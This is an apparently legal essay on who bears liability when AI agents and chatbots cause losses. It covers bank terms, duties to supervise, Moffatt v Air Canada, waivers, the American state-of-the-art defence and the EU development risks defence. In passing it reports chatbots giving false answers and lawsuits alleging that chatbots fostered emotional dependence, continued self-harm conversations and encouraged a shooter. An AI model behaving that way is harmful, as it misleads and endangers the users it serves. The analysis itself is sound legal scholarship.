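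Consumers have a much better case when a criminal steals the password from the agent or tricks the agent into paying. They never gave the criminal access, and the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery. Citi's clause on leaked passwords is hard to reconcile with that. Citi qualifies the customer's responsibility for an agent's errors by reference to applicable law, but its sentence about leaks has no such qualification. Citi's refusal to investigate also seems to conflict with the Act, which requires banks to look into errors that consumers report. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

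The federal limits do not cover business accounts or wire transfers. The exclusion of wires could be decisive in the earlier example if the household agent used one to send the user's savings to an old account number. Under Citi's terms, the bank receiving a wire may pay whoever holds the numbered account, and the transfer may be final even if the name does not match.

### How a duty to check becomes the user's fault

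Citi tells customers to monitor their agents, and AI developers give similar instructions about output. OpenAI's 2024 terms told users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. If a user skips this check and suffers a loss because the output is wrong, the developer can argue that the user broke the contract. It can also argue that the user was careless, which reduces damages under comparative fault, and that nobody who had been told to check the output could reasonably have relied on it, which would defeat a misrepresentation claim.

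None of these arguments requires proof that the user understood the particular danger. The dispute shifts from how often the system fails to what the user did in a single incident.

*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) criticises this pattern. A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in a particular decision alongside an algorithm. Some systems need this person to function, and others use one to catch errors. Tschider argues that companies can also use the person to absorb liability that would otherwise reach the system's creator. Defendants have long blamed human error, and a human supervisor gives them more opportunities to do so. In Tschider's view, contract terms now make consumers supervise AI that they "do not and cannot understand". People also tend to trust automated decisions too readily, so the supervisor may be least watchful when the system is wrong.

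The argument for telling users to supervise an AI system is persuasive for some tasks and weak for others. A lawyer can check a citation in a minute, which is far easier than it is for a developer to stop a model from ever inventing a case, so it makes sense to expect the lawyer to check. The instruction makes less sense when checking takes as long as doing the work, or when the system acts faster than a person can follow.

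Tschider does not consider someone who reviews a decision afterwards to be in the loop, because the decision has already been made. By that test, a customer who monitors an agent through bank statements is outside the loop and can only discover a loss, whereas someone who has to approve each payment first could prevent it. According to Albu, Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital lets AI assistants set up trades that the user must approve, but does not let them make payments or withdrawals. A duty to supervise is fairer when the product gives the supervisor an effective way to intervene.

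A warning to the user can even defeat somebody else's claim. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist false information that he had been accused of embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, although Walters himself had agreed to no terms, partly because the journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and so could not reasonably have taken its answer as fact. The journalist had doubted the answer and never published it, and the result would be harder to accept if the story had spread.

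### Air Canada's chatbot

A deployer had less success with a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline did not give the discount after travel, as another page of the site explained, and refused the refund.

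Air Canada suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

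Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. The tribunal asked why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It also rejected the airline's argument from its contract terms, because the airline had not produced them. A small claims decision does not bind other courts, and a prominent warning beside the chatbot might have changed the result. Still, the reasoning limits what a deployer can expect its customers to check, since they can reasonably assume that a company knows its own prices.

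A deployer in this position is liable to the customer for the chatbot's error. If it bought the model under standard business terms, it can claim little from the developer, whose indemnity probably covers only intellectual property claims. A large airline can negotiate better terms or absorb the loss, but one serious accident could cost a small home-services firm more than the business is worth.

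### Where the law stops these terms

Courts are most suspicious of a contract term when someone has been physically hurt. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital required a patient to sign away any negligence claim before admission. California's highest court refused to enforce the release because the hospital provided an essential public service and the patient had no real choice. American courts often enforce waivers for optional activities such as skiing, but usually not when the company was grossly negligent.

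This distinction may work against early users. While most people manage without household agents, the agents are closer to ski lifts than to hospitals, so a court may enforce a waiver against the first subscribers that it would strike down once people depended on such agents. Product liability law protects early users better. The American Law Institute's 1998 guidance would not let sellers of new products use disclaimers or waivers to defeat an otherwise valid injury claim, and the Uniform Commercial Code presumes that a limit on damages for injury from consumer goods is unconscionable. Whether an AI system counts as a product remains unsettled in the United States, so this protection is uncertain where only software is sold.

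European and British law intervenes more directly. British businesses cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense, contrary to good faith. That rule can also apply to financial losses, and it might invalidate a $100 cap on a developer's liability for its own carelessness, although a court would have to judge each term in context.

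Article 15 of the new EU Product Liability Directive prevents contracts and national law from limiting or excluding a company's liability to the injured person under the directive. If the household agent orders the wrong dose in Lisbon, a cap in the subscription terms has no effect on the user's claim for the injury. Article 15 protects only claims that the directive covers, which do not include the lost savings. It also applies only to liability to the injured person, so developers and deployers remain largely free to divide the cost between themselves.

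Instructions to supervise can still reduce what a developer owes when Article 15 prevents it from relying on its liability cap. The directive lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person's own fault contributed to the harm, so the developer could argue that the user ignored an instruction to check every dose. Under the directive's preamble, a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe, so the dispute would be over how careless the user was, not whether the developer was liable at all.

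### Whether early users can price the risk

The case for enforcing these terms is that users know better than developers how much a failure could cost them. One subscriber uses a chatbot to write birthday poems and another to move $1 million, and both pay $20 a month. If the developer had to cover every loss, it would have to raise the price for everyone or refuse the risky uses. With a cap on liability, the subscriber with $1 million at stake has a reason to buy insurance, negotiate a better contract or check the work. An English court reached a similar position in *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), where a carrier who delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late did not have to pay for the mill's lost profits, because it had not known that the mill was idle.

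That argument works well between companies with lawyers, but it assumes that the party accepting the risk can estimate it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a year, and each misdirected payment costs the user $500. The user's expected loss is $5 a year if one payment in 100,000 is misdirected, and $500 a year if one in 1,000 is. Early in adoption, users have almost no evidence about which rate is closer to the truth, so they cannot tell whether protection at $50 a year is good value.

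The developer may not know the rate either, which partly explains why it caps its liability. But it can see failures across all its users, while each user sees only their own. In *Pierce v. Winsor*, the loss fell on the side expected to know the danger. That reasoning favours the user here, at least for errors the user had no practical way to catch. It gives less support to a claim against the bank, which knows even less about the agent than the user does.

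Some firms have started to accept part of the risk. According to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*, the company is extending purchase protection to transactions made by AI agents. The agents work within spending limits and merchant preferences, and there is a verified record of what the cardholder wanted. The risk is easier to price because the limits restrict how much one error can cost and the record helps show whether the agent followed its instructions. A customer who gives an agent the password to a whole bank account has neither the limits nor the record.

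## State of the art in American product liability

Terms of service do not protect a developer from claims by a neighbour who never accepted them, and a court may refuse to enforce them against an injured customer. The developer then needs a defence that does not depend on consent, which under American product liability law will usually be the state of the art.

Courts use "state of the art" loosely. In *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!*, Ausness found that they have applied it to industry custom, to private and government safety standards, and to the knowledge or technology that was reasonably feasible when the manufacturer made the product. The difference between knowledge and technology matters when a product is new, because a company may be able to build a safer product without having any reason to think it should.

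### Custom, technology and knowledge

Custom is what companies in a trade normally do. Most courts let a manufacturer show that it followed custom, but they do not treat this as proof that the product was safe, because a whole industry can fall behind. Judge Learned Hand made this point in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs that had no working radios, missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Ausness gives the example of *Hillrichs v. Avco Corp.* (1994), in which the rollers of a cornpicker caught a man's hand. No cornpicker on the market had an emergency stop, but printing presses did, and adding one would have cost less than fifty dollars. The man recovered damages for the extra injury he suffered because he could not switch the machine off quickly.

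Courts that look to the best available technology ask what engineers could have built, even if nobody was selling it. Courts that look to the limit of knowledge treat a danger as knowable if any scientist could have discovered it with the research and tests of the day, even if nobody did.

The household agent, which sometimes carries a value from one task into another, could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose that when the developer released it, no competing agent kept its tasks separate. Banking software had done so for years, and the developer could have copied the method cheaply. But nobody had yet seen an agent mix up values, and no test then available would have revealed the problem.

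The agent met industry custom because it was as safe as its rivals, which helps the developer but does not decide the case. It fell short of the available technology because a safer design existed in a neighbouring field, as the emergency stop did. If the standard is the limit of knowledge, the developer has an excuse, because nobody could have known that an agent needed the safeguard.

### Weighing risk against usefulness

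American law recognises three kinds of product defect: manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a cracked part, and the state of the art rarely matters in such cases. Failures of AI models will mostly raise questions of design or warning, since every copy of a model is the same.

Courts usually judge a design by the risk-utility test, which compares a product's dangers with its benefits. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982) gives the example of a car without seatbelts. The car does more good than harm, but it is still unsafe, because seatbelts would reduce the danger without making the car less useful. In 1973, John Wade, a law school dean, listed seven factors for courts to weigh. They include how likely and how serious an injury is, whether a safer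 substitute exists, whether the manufacturer could remove the danger without spoiling the product, and whether users could protect themselves by taking care.

The American Law Institute's 1998 guidance, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Suppose that keeping the agent's tasks separate would cost $3 a year per household, and that the flaw injures one household in 10,000 each year at an average cost of $80,000. The expected cost of injuries is then $8 per household, so a reasonable developer would add the safeguard. If the flaw injured only one household in 100,000, the expected cost would be 80 cents, and the developer could reasonably leave the safeguard out.

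During the early adoption period, nobody knows the true accident rate. The first claimant may have only one accident and no rate to cite, while later claimants can cite earlier accidents as evidence. The Restatement also counts only the risks that the developer could foresee.

Proving an alternative design is also difficult when the product is a neural network, because no expert can point to the faulty line of code and write a better one. A claimant will do better to propose a change around the model, such as a limit on open tasks or a rule that a person must approve every order for medicine. Ausness would require the claimant to prove that the alternative was technically and commercially feasible at the time of sale, but not that anyone was selling it. New Hampshire's highest court refused to adopt the Restatement's requirement in *Vautour v. Body Masters* (2001), partly because it might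 create an impossible obstacle for people injured by badly designed products.

California, where many of the chatbot suits are pending, is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant who shows that the design caused the injury can shift the burden to the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This helps claimants a great deal when only the developer has the test results.

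### New Jersey and the unknowable danger

*Beshada* combined six lawsuits by workers who had handled asbestos products, some of them since the 1930s, and by the families of workers who had died. The manufacturers had given no warning before the 1960s. They argued that nobody knew until then that insulation workers were at risk, because doctors thought the danger was limited to textile mills, which had far more dust. A Texas judge had found that the industry could be taken to have known of the risk by the mid-1930s. The New Jersey judges assumed that the manufacturers were right about what was known, but still refused to let them use it as a defence.

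The judges' main reason was that strict liability depends on whether the product was unsafe, not on what its maker knew. Asbestos was unsafe, and the argument that nobody could have known this concerned only whether the manufacturers had been careless. Following the legal scholar Page Keeton, the judges also reasoned that a manufacturer was already liable for a danger that only a genius could have discovered, so it made little sense to excuse it from liability for an equally great danger that nobody could have discovered.

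The judges also wanted prices to reflect the cost of injuries. The manufacturers answered that no company can price a hazard nobody has predicted, and that the cost would just raise everyone's insurance premiums. The judges saw some truth in this but thought higher premiums were better than leaving the cost with the sick workers. They added that what is knowable depends partly on how much industry spends on safety research, and that liability would encourage it to spend more.

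The judges' last reason was practical. To argue about what was knowable, each side would have to hire experts in the history of science to speculate about what researchers could have found in a given year, and the judges doubted that jurors could follow the testimony. The question would be even harder with AI. Years from now, a jury might have to decide whether anyone in the spring of 2026 could have devised a test for a flaw in a model that the developer had replaced by that autumn.

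Two years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court reconsidered its position in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). Carol Ann Feldman's father, a doctor, had given her the antibiotic Declomycin for childhood infections between 1960 and 1963, and her permanent teeth came in grey. The manufacturer said that nobody knew of this side effect when it sold the drug without a warning. The court reasoned that "a warning that a product may have an unknowable danger warns one of nothing" and held that a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers that it knew about or should have known about from reasonably obtainable information.

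The *Feldman* court did not overrule *Beshada* but limited it to its own circumstances. It did not make clear what was special about those circumstances, though it stressed that *Feldman* involved drugs vital to health and noted that the asbestos companies in *Beshada* might have had early information about the danger.

The court in *Feldman* still overturned the jury verdict in the manufacturer's favor and ordered a new trial, for reasons that would trouble an AI developer. The judges made the manufacturer prove that information about the drug's danger was unavailable, because it was the expert and had put the drug on the market for profit. They expected it to keep up with research in its field and to take doctors' complaints into account without waiting for conclusive studies. They also rejected the trial judge's use of 1960 as the date for judging its knowledge. The company could not claim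 ignorance for at least 1963, because it had proposed a warning to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in November 1962 and then kept selling Declomycin without one for most of the following year.

According to Ausness, most courts have followed *Feldman*. The Restatement takes the same position, but the highest courts of Montana and Wisconsin took the stricter view as late as 1997 and 2001. New Jersey Courts' *Products Liability* (2020), an official history, records that people came to think *Beshada* had gone too far, and that by the mid-1980s large awards had created sympathy for manufacturers.

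Under *Feldman*, a child who took Declomycin only in 1960 might recover nothing, while one who took it in 1963 would have a strong claim for the same grey teeth. The early users whose injuries revealed the danger to the manufacturer are the most likely to go uncompensated, as with the victims of the nitroglycerine explosions of 1866.

### State statutes

Many state legislatures have written the state of the art into law, with different effects. New Jersey's Products Liability Act of 1987 protects a manufacturer from a design claim if no practical and technically feasible alternative existed when the product left its control. According to *After The Sale*, the law firm Riker Danzig's account of the Act, this is an absolute defence to a design claim but not to a warning claim. The Act makes a narrow exception for extremely dangerous products with little or no usefulness.

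Missouri's statute does almost the opposite. It makes the state of the art a complete defence to a strict liability claim for failure to warn, if the manufacturer proves that nobody could reasonably have discovered the danger, but no defence to a design claim. Florida requires the jury in a design case to consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture, not at the time of the injury. Indiana presumes that a product was not defective if it met the generally recognised state of the art, but the claimant can rebut the presumption.

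A developer whose agent had an undiscoverable flaw would therefore rather defend a warning claim in Missouri. It would have a stronger statutory defence against a design claim in New Jersey, if it could show that nobody knew how to build a safer agent. Early users in different states could suffer the same failure and get different results in court.

### When a safer version arrives

Courts generally judge a design by what was possible when the manufacturer sold the product. Suppose the developer releases the household agent with a flaw in January and a corrected version in April, and the old version injures a user in June. The April release does not by itself make the January version defective, but it is useful evidence because a fix that took three months may well have been feasible in January.

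Federal evidence rules stop a claimant from using a repair made after the accident to prove a defect, but they allow it as proof that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes that. They do not exclude improvements the company released before the accident. California's state courts do not apply their equivalent rule to strict liability claims.

Using January's state of the art makes more sense for a cornpicker than for a subscription. The household agent runs on the developer's servers, so the developer supplies it again every day, and a claimant can argue that each day's service should meet that day's state of the art. *Feldman* supports this argument, because the court considered what the manufacturer knew throughout the years it supplied the drug. A developer would reply that the user bought one product in January and chose not to upgrade. That reply is fair if the user refused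 a free and clearly explained update, but weak if the developer kept offering the old version after learning of the flaw. A model that users download and run on their own computers is closer to the cornpicker, because the developer no longer controls it.

Even when a product was acceptable at the time of sale, the seller may have to warn customers later. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a man was seriously injured when he fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Three years earlier, the family of someone killed in a similar fall had asked the manufacturer, Textron, to put a warning on the back of its cars. The only warning was on the dashboard, where a person riding on the back would not see it. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire predicted that the state would recognise a duty to warn after sale, and it let the claim proceed.

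Under the Restatement rule that the judge applied, the seller must warn if it knows or should know of a substantial risk, the risk is serious enough to justify the effort of warning, it can identify the people who need the warning and assume they are unaware of the danger, and it can reach them with a warning they can act on. A developer that runs an online agent can meet these conditions more easily than a maker of golf cars, because it has every subscriber's account and can message all of them within minutes. It would struggle to find people who had downloaded a model anonymously.

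The post-sale duty to warn covers newly discovered dangers. A manufacturer does not normally have to tell past customers every time it invents a better safety device. This distinction is harder to draw for software, because one update may both improve the model generally and fix a fault that had been endangering people.

Courts are much less willing to make a company withdraw or replace a product. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog that defends drug and device makers, quotes the Restatement's explanation that manufacturers would face "incalculable costs" if every safety improvement created a duty to recall. On this view, government agencies are better placed than juries to decide on recalls. A company that starts a recall voluntarily must still carry it out with reasonable care.

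The cost argument is much weaker for software that updates over the internet. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention, mainly through a software update. But businesses build their own systems around a particular version of an AI model, and if that version is withdrawn, its replacement may fail in ways they have not learned to catch. Users may also object. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, complaints led it to restore the model for paying subscribers within days, and it did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

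A general duty to recall every old model would therefore go too far. Claimants may not need such a duty, because a developer that knowingly keeps serving a dangerous version is in much the same position as Declomycin's manufacturer was in 1963.

### Known kinds of failure and unknown instances

A developer may know that AI agents confuse details between tasks without knowing that its own agent will put one medicine's dose into the order for another. The developer will say that this particular failure was unknown, while the user will say that researchers had described the general problem for years.

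*Feldman* is a close parallel. Declomycin was a tetracycline antibiotic, and the early evidence of stained teeth concerned other tetracyclines. In 1963 the FDA told the manufacturer to add a warning to those drugs but not to Declomycin, for which it saw practically no specific clinical evidence. The judges nevertheless thought the manufacturer had known enough to warn about Declomycin by November 1962. Knowledge about the other tetracyclines was enough, at least once the company itself had proposed a warning for every tetracycline it sold.

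An AI developer can fairly object that two tetracyclines resemble each other more than two kinds of model error do. If knowing that models make mistakes were enough, every failure would be foreseeable and the state-of-the-art defence would disappear. It is better to ask what the general knowledge would have led a careful developer to test. Reports that agents confuse account numbers when many tasks are open would lead that developer to test agents with many tasks open, including medicine orders. Knowing only that models make mistakes would not suggest any particular test. This fits Herbosch's view that developers can foresee types of output, though a court would still have to decide how broadly to describe the type.

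This holds the developer and the user to different standards, since a user who knows only that AI makes mistakes has not accepted the risk of a wrong dose. The difference is fair because the developer can run thousands of tests and read all its customers' complaints, and courts expect a manufacturer to have an expert's knowledge. In states that follow *Feldman* on the burden of proof, the developer also has to prove its ignorance, which means opening its test records and complaint files.

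### Chatbots in court

All of this assumes that the AI system is a product. The leading decision is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case Megan Garcia filed in federal court in Florida in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had become deeply attached to chatbots on the Character.AI app. The company argued that it provided a service and that the chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. She also declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbots' output was speech.

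Google, which had hired the app's founders and licensed its technology, was also a defendant and argued that it had not made the app. Garcia alleged that Google had known about the dangers, partly from its own earlier work on similar chatbots, and the judge let her claims against Google go ahead too. Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether a safer design was feasible or what the companies should have known. The 2025 decision does not bind other courts, but claimants can use it to challenge a chatbot's design without challenging what it says.

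The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that it had rushed GPT-4o to market and designed it to encourage emotional dependence. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It also argued that his use was unforeseeable and that he had broken its rules, which barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred users from discussing self-harm.

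That argument depends heavily on when OpenAI learned of the problem. In August 2025, four months after his death, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and said it had learned this over time. If it knew before April 2025, it will have difficulty arguing that the danger was unknown. If it learned only afterwards, it has a stronger defense to the failure-to-warn claim, because California requires warnings only about known or knowable risks. The parents could still argue that stopping or redirecting such conversations was a feasible alternative design.

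The number of suits has grown quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted thirteen new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026. It also reports that California's courts are handling many earlier suits in one coordinated proceeding, which had 33 cases on 1 December, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026). The main legal questions remain open. *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (KQED, 2026) describes families who are still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

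Eight of the October complaints came from state attorneys general. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making false claims about safety, which the states can try to prove without showing that ChatGPT was a defective product. They also allege that whistleblowers and internal critics had shown that the company should have known about the dangers, and that it released one model after another with too little testing. Such evidence could weaken a state-of-the-art defence in the private suits, since a company cannot easily argue that a danger was unknowable if its own staff had described it.

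OpenAI has relied more directly on its lack of knowledge in a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the claimant says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company told the court that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him. OpenAI may well be right that it did not know about this attack. The claimant's best reply would be that OpenAI knew users might discuss violence with ChatGPT and should have designed it to respond safely to any user.

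## The development risks defence in European law

The development risks defence in European law depends only on knowledge, whereas the American state-of-the-art defence can depend on custom, technology or knowledge. To use the European defence, a producer must prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It is irrelevant that competitors sold equally dangerous products or that a safer design was expensive.

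### The compromise of 1985

The dispute over undiscoverable defects goes back to thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 and prescribed to pregnant women for nausea. About 4,000 babies were born with malformations, according to *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (Izquierdo Grau, 2024). West Germany responded with a Medicines Act in 1976 that made drug companies liable even for dangers nobody could have known about. In the same year, a first draft of the European product liability directive proposed that rule for all products. In 1979 the European Parliament asked for an exemption for undiscoverable defects.

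Supporters of the exemption argued that insurers could not price an unknowable danger and that companies would hold back new products. Opponents thought the injured person was even less able to foresee the danger or insure against it. The member states could not agree, so the final text of 1985 included the defence in Article 7(e) but let each country remove it from its own law under Article 15. Under the defence, a producer could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when the product went into circulation.

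Most countries kept the defence. Finland and Luxembourg removed it completely, Spain removed it for medicines and food, and France removed it for products made from the human body, such as blood.

### Knowledge that a producer could have reached

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 worded the defence more generously for producers. The test was whether a producer of the same kind of product might be expected to have discovered the defect. The European Commission sued, arguing that this let companies escape liability by showing that they had behaved reasonably, which would turn strict liability back into negligence.

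The European Court of Justice dismissed the case in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997) because the Commission could not point to any British judgment that had read the Act in that way. The Court still interpreted the defence strictly. The test is the objective state of knowledge, including "the most advanced level of such knowledge", and neither the producer's own ignorance nor the usual practice in its industry is an excuse. The Court's one concession to producers was that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product went into circulation.

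Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the Court, illustrated this with a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal. He thought it unreasonable to expect a European producer to know of such work, but he also thought a single scientist's accessible warning was enough to defeat the defence, even if every other expert disagreed.

Izquierdo Grau notes that machine translation has made it much harder to plead ignorance of foreign research. AI researchers also publish a great deal, and on Tesauro's view one paper describing agents that mix up values between tasks would defeat the defence for the household agent's developer, even if none of the developer's engineers had read it.

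### Infected blood

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people who had contracted hepatitis C from blood transfusions or blood products sued in the English High Court. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried an unidentified form of hepatitis. Until scientists found the virus in the late 1980s and developed a test for it, nobody could tell which bags were infected. The blood authority argued that the defence covered defects that nobody could detect in a particular bag.

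Mr Justice Burton disagreed. In his view the defence protects producers from liability for unknown dangers, and anyone who keeps supplying a product after its danger is known does so at their own risk, even if no test can identify the bad units. He accepted that the defence might cover such a product before anyone knew of the problem, but not afterwards.

A court in Amsterdam had reached the opposite result two years earlier. A patient had contracted HIV from donated blood because the donor's infection was too recent for any test to detect. The court accepted the defence, although the risk of HIV in blood was already well known. The wording of the 1985 directive allows either result, since "the defect" can mean the virus in one bag or the presence of the virus in donated blood generally. Burton's reading, the second, fits strict liability better, because the first would let a producer use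 the defence for any faulty item that its inspectors had no means of detecting. Germany's highest civil court had reasoned in much the same way in a 1995 case about a mineral water bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack.

Burton also treated research that a company keeps inside its own laboratory as inaccessible to everyone else. That could protect small AI developers, because much of what is known about how advanced models fail is in the unpublished test results of a few large companies. A small developer could use the defence for a flaw that a larger rival had found but not disclosed, though the rival could not, because its own discovery shows that the flaw was discoverable.

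### Software as a product

The European Union's 2024 directive keeps the defence but changes many of the rules around it. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which would have left products released on that day covered by neither the old directive nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

Software is now a product however the customer gets it, including through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

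According to the preamble to the EU directive, information such as the content of e-books and media files is not a product. This will cause trouble with chatbots, because a chatbot is software and its answers are information. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that a newspaper containing wrong health advice was not a defective product. A developer whose chatbot recommends a harmful dose could rely on that ruling, while the user would argue that the software malfunctioned. Most of this argument does not arise with the household agent, because it placed the order itself.

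People who already use AI systems gain less from the new rules, because a system released before 9 December 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software. A substantial modification brings the system under the new rules from the date of the change. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates, changes or increases a hazard. A developer that replaces the model behind its agent in 2027 might therefore still be under the old law if it had planned for such replacements from the start.

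### When the knowledge has to exist

Under the 1985 directive, the defence depended only on the state of knowledge when the product went into circulation. Article 11(1)(e) of the new directive refers to that moment too, but adds "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", which lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. For a product that runs on its developer's servers, the added words are the most important part of the clause. Some summaries omit them. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) describes the test as one of knowledge "at the time of marketing", and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) refers to the product's release.

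Suppose the developer releases the household agent in January 2027 with a flaw that nobody could have discovered at the time. The agent injures one user in March, investigators explain the flaw in June, and the agent injures a second user in September. Under the old rule, both users would lose because the flaw was undiscoverable in January. Under the new rule, the second user should win because the flaw was discoverable by September and the developer still controlled the agent.

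A developer might reply that the word "or" lets it choose whichever moment suits it. But the passage of the preamble that explains the defence mentions only the period of control, although a later passage on national exclusions repeats both moments. The added words would also have almost no effect if the developer could ignore them.

The first user's case is harder. Read literally, the clause also helps this user, because the flaw became discoverable while the developer still controlled the product, though only after the injury. The developer would answer that it could not have acted in March on knowledge that became available only in June. Courts will probably agree, since the literal reading would almost eliminate the defence for online products. However, the directive does not mention the date of the injury, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

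### Defects that appear after release

Article 11(1)(c) contains a separate defence that is easy to confuse with this one. It lets a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes that defence when the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update, a related digital service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control.

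The adopted text appears to let a developer use the development risks defence even while it controls its software. Article 11(2) makes an exception only to point (c), and the development risks defence is in point (e). Point (e) also refers to the period of control, a reference that would be pointless if control ruled the defence out. Izquierdo Grau, analysing the 2022 proposal, had concluded that manufacturers could not claim development risks while a digital product remained within their control.

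If an April update caused the agent to mix up values, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the January version was sound. It could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the new flaw. If the developer had released a safety update and the user had failed to install it, the user's carelessness could reduce or eliminate the compensation. Wrongdoing by a third party, such as a hacker who exploits a defect, does not reduce what the developer owes.

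### Proving a defect that nobody can explain

The defence matters only once the claimant has established a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people generally are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

Besides the presumptions about undisclosed evidence and obvious malfunctions, a court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Failing to keep logs that the law requires counts as such a breach. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused any damage typical of it. The presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove can cover the causal link as well as the defect, and the claimant does not have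 to explain how the AI system works. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their draft laws. This may make the presumption easier to use there.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, but they make the development risks defence harder to use. A claimant can now win without identifying the flaw, but a developer using the defence has to prove that the flaw was undiscoverable, which it can hardly do without identifying it. If the agent orders the wrong dose and nobody ever works out why, the court may presume a defect because the malfunction was obvious, and the developer has no specific flaw that it can try to prove was undiscoverable.

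A deployer that counts as a manufacturer because it sells the agent under its own brand is in an even weaker position. A home-services firm with no AI engineers, for example, has to meet the same standard of the most advanced accessible knowledge, and it will depend on the developer for the evidence.

### Which countries keep the defence

Article 18 keeps the compromise of 1985. A country that already denies the defence may continue to do so if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A country that adds a new exclusion must limit it to specific categories of product, justify it by a public interest and keep it proportionate. The country must then normally wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion. A government could use this procedure to deny the defence for AI systems, or for AI agents that control machinery.

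None of the exclusions the three law firms describe concerns AI. The table combines their accounts with Januschewsky's (2026) report in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany published its new law on 27 October.

| Country | Progress of the new law | Development risks defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Adopted December 2025 | Kept, but limited for medicines |
| Croatia | Adopted July 2026 | Kept |
| Germany | Published October 2026 | Kept, except for genetic engineering products; certain medicines have their own law |
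| Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Netherlands, Slovakia, Sweden | Drafts, as of August 2026 | Kept |
| Finland | Draft, as of August 2026 | Excluded, as before |

Lithuania has also adopted its law. In August, Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Januschewsky reports that five days before the deadline, Austria had only a ministry draft, which had not yet gone to parliament as a government bill.

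Delay disadvantages injured people, because a directive binds governments and does not by itself create duties for private companies. Until Spain passes its law, a person injured by an AI agent in Madrid will have to rely on existing Spanish rules, which the courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. If that fails, the person may be able to sue the Spanish state for passing the law late, and the public would pay for harm caused by the developer's defect.

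### The United Kingdom

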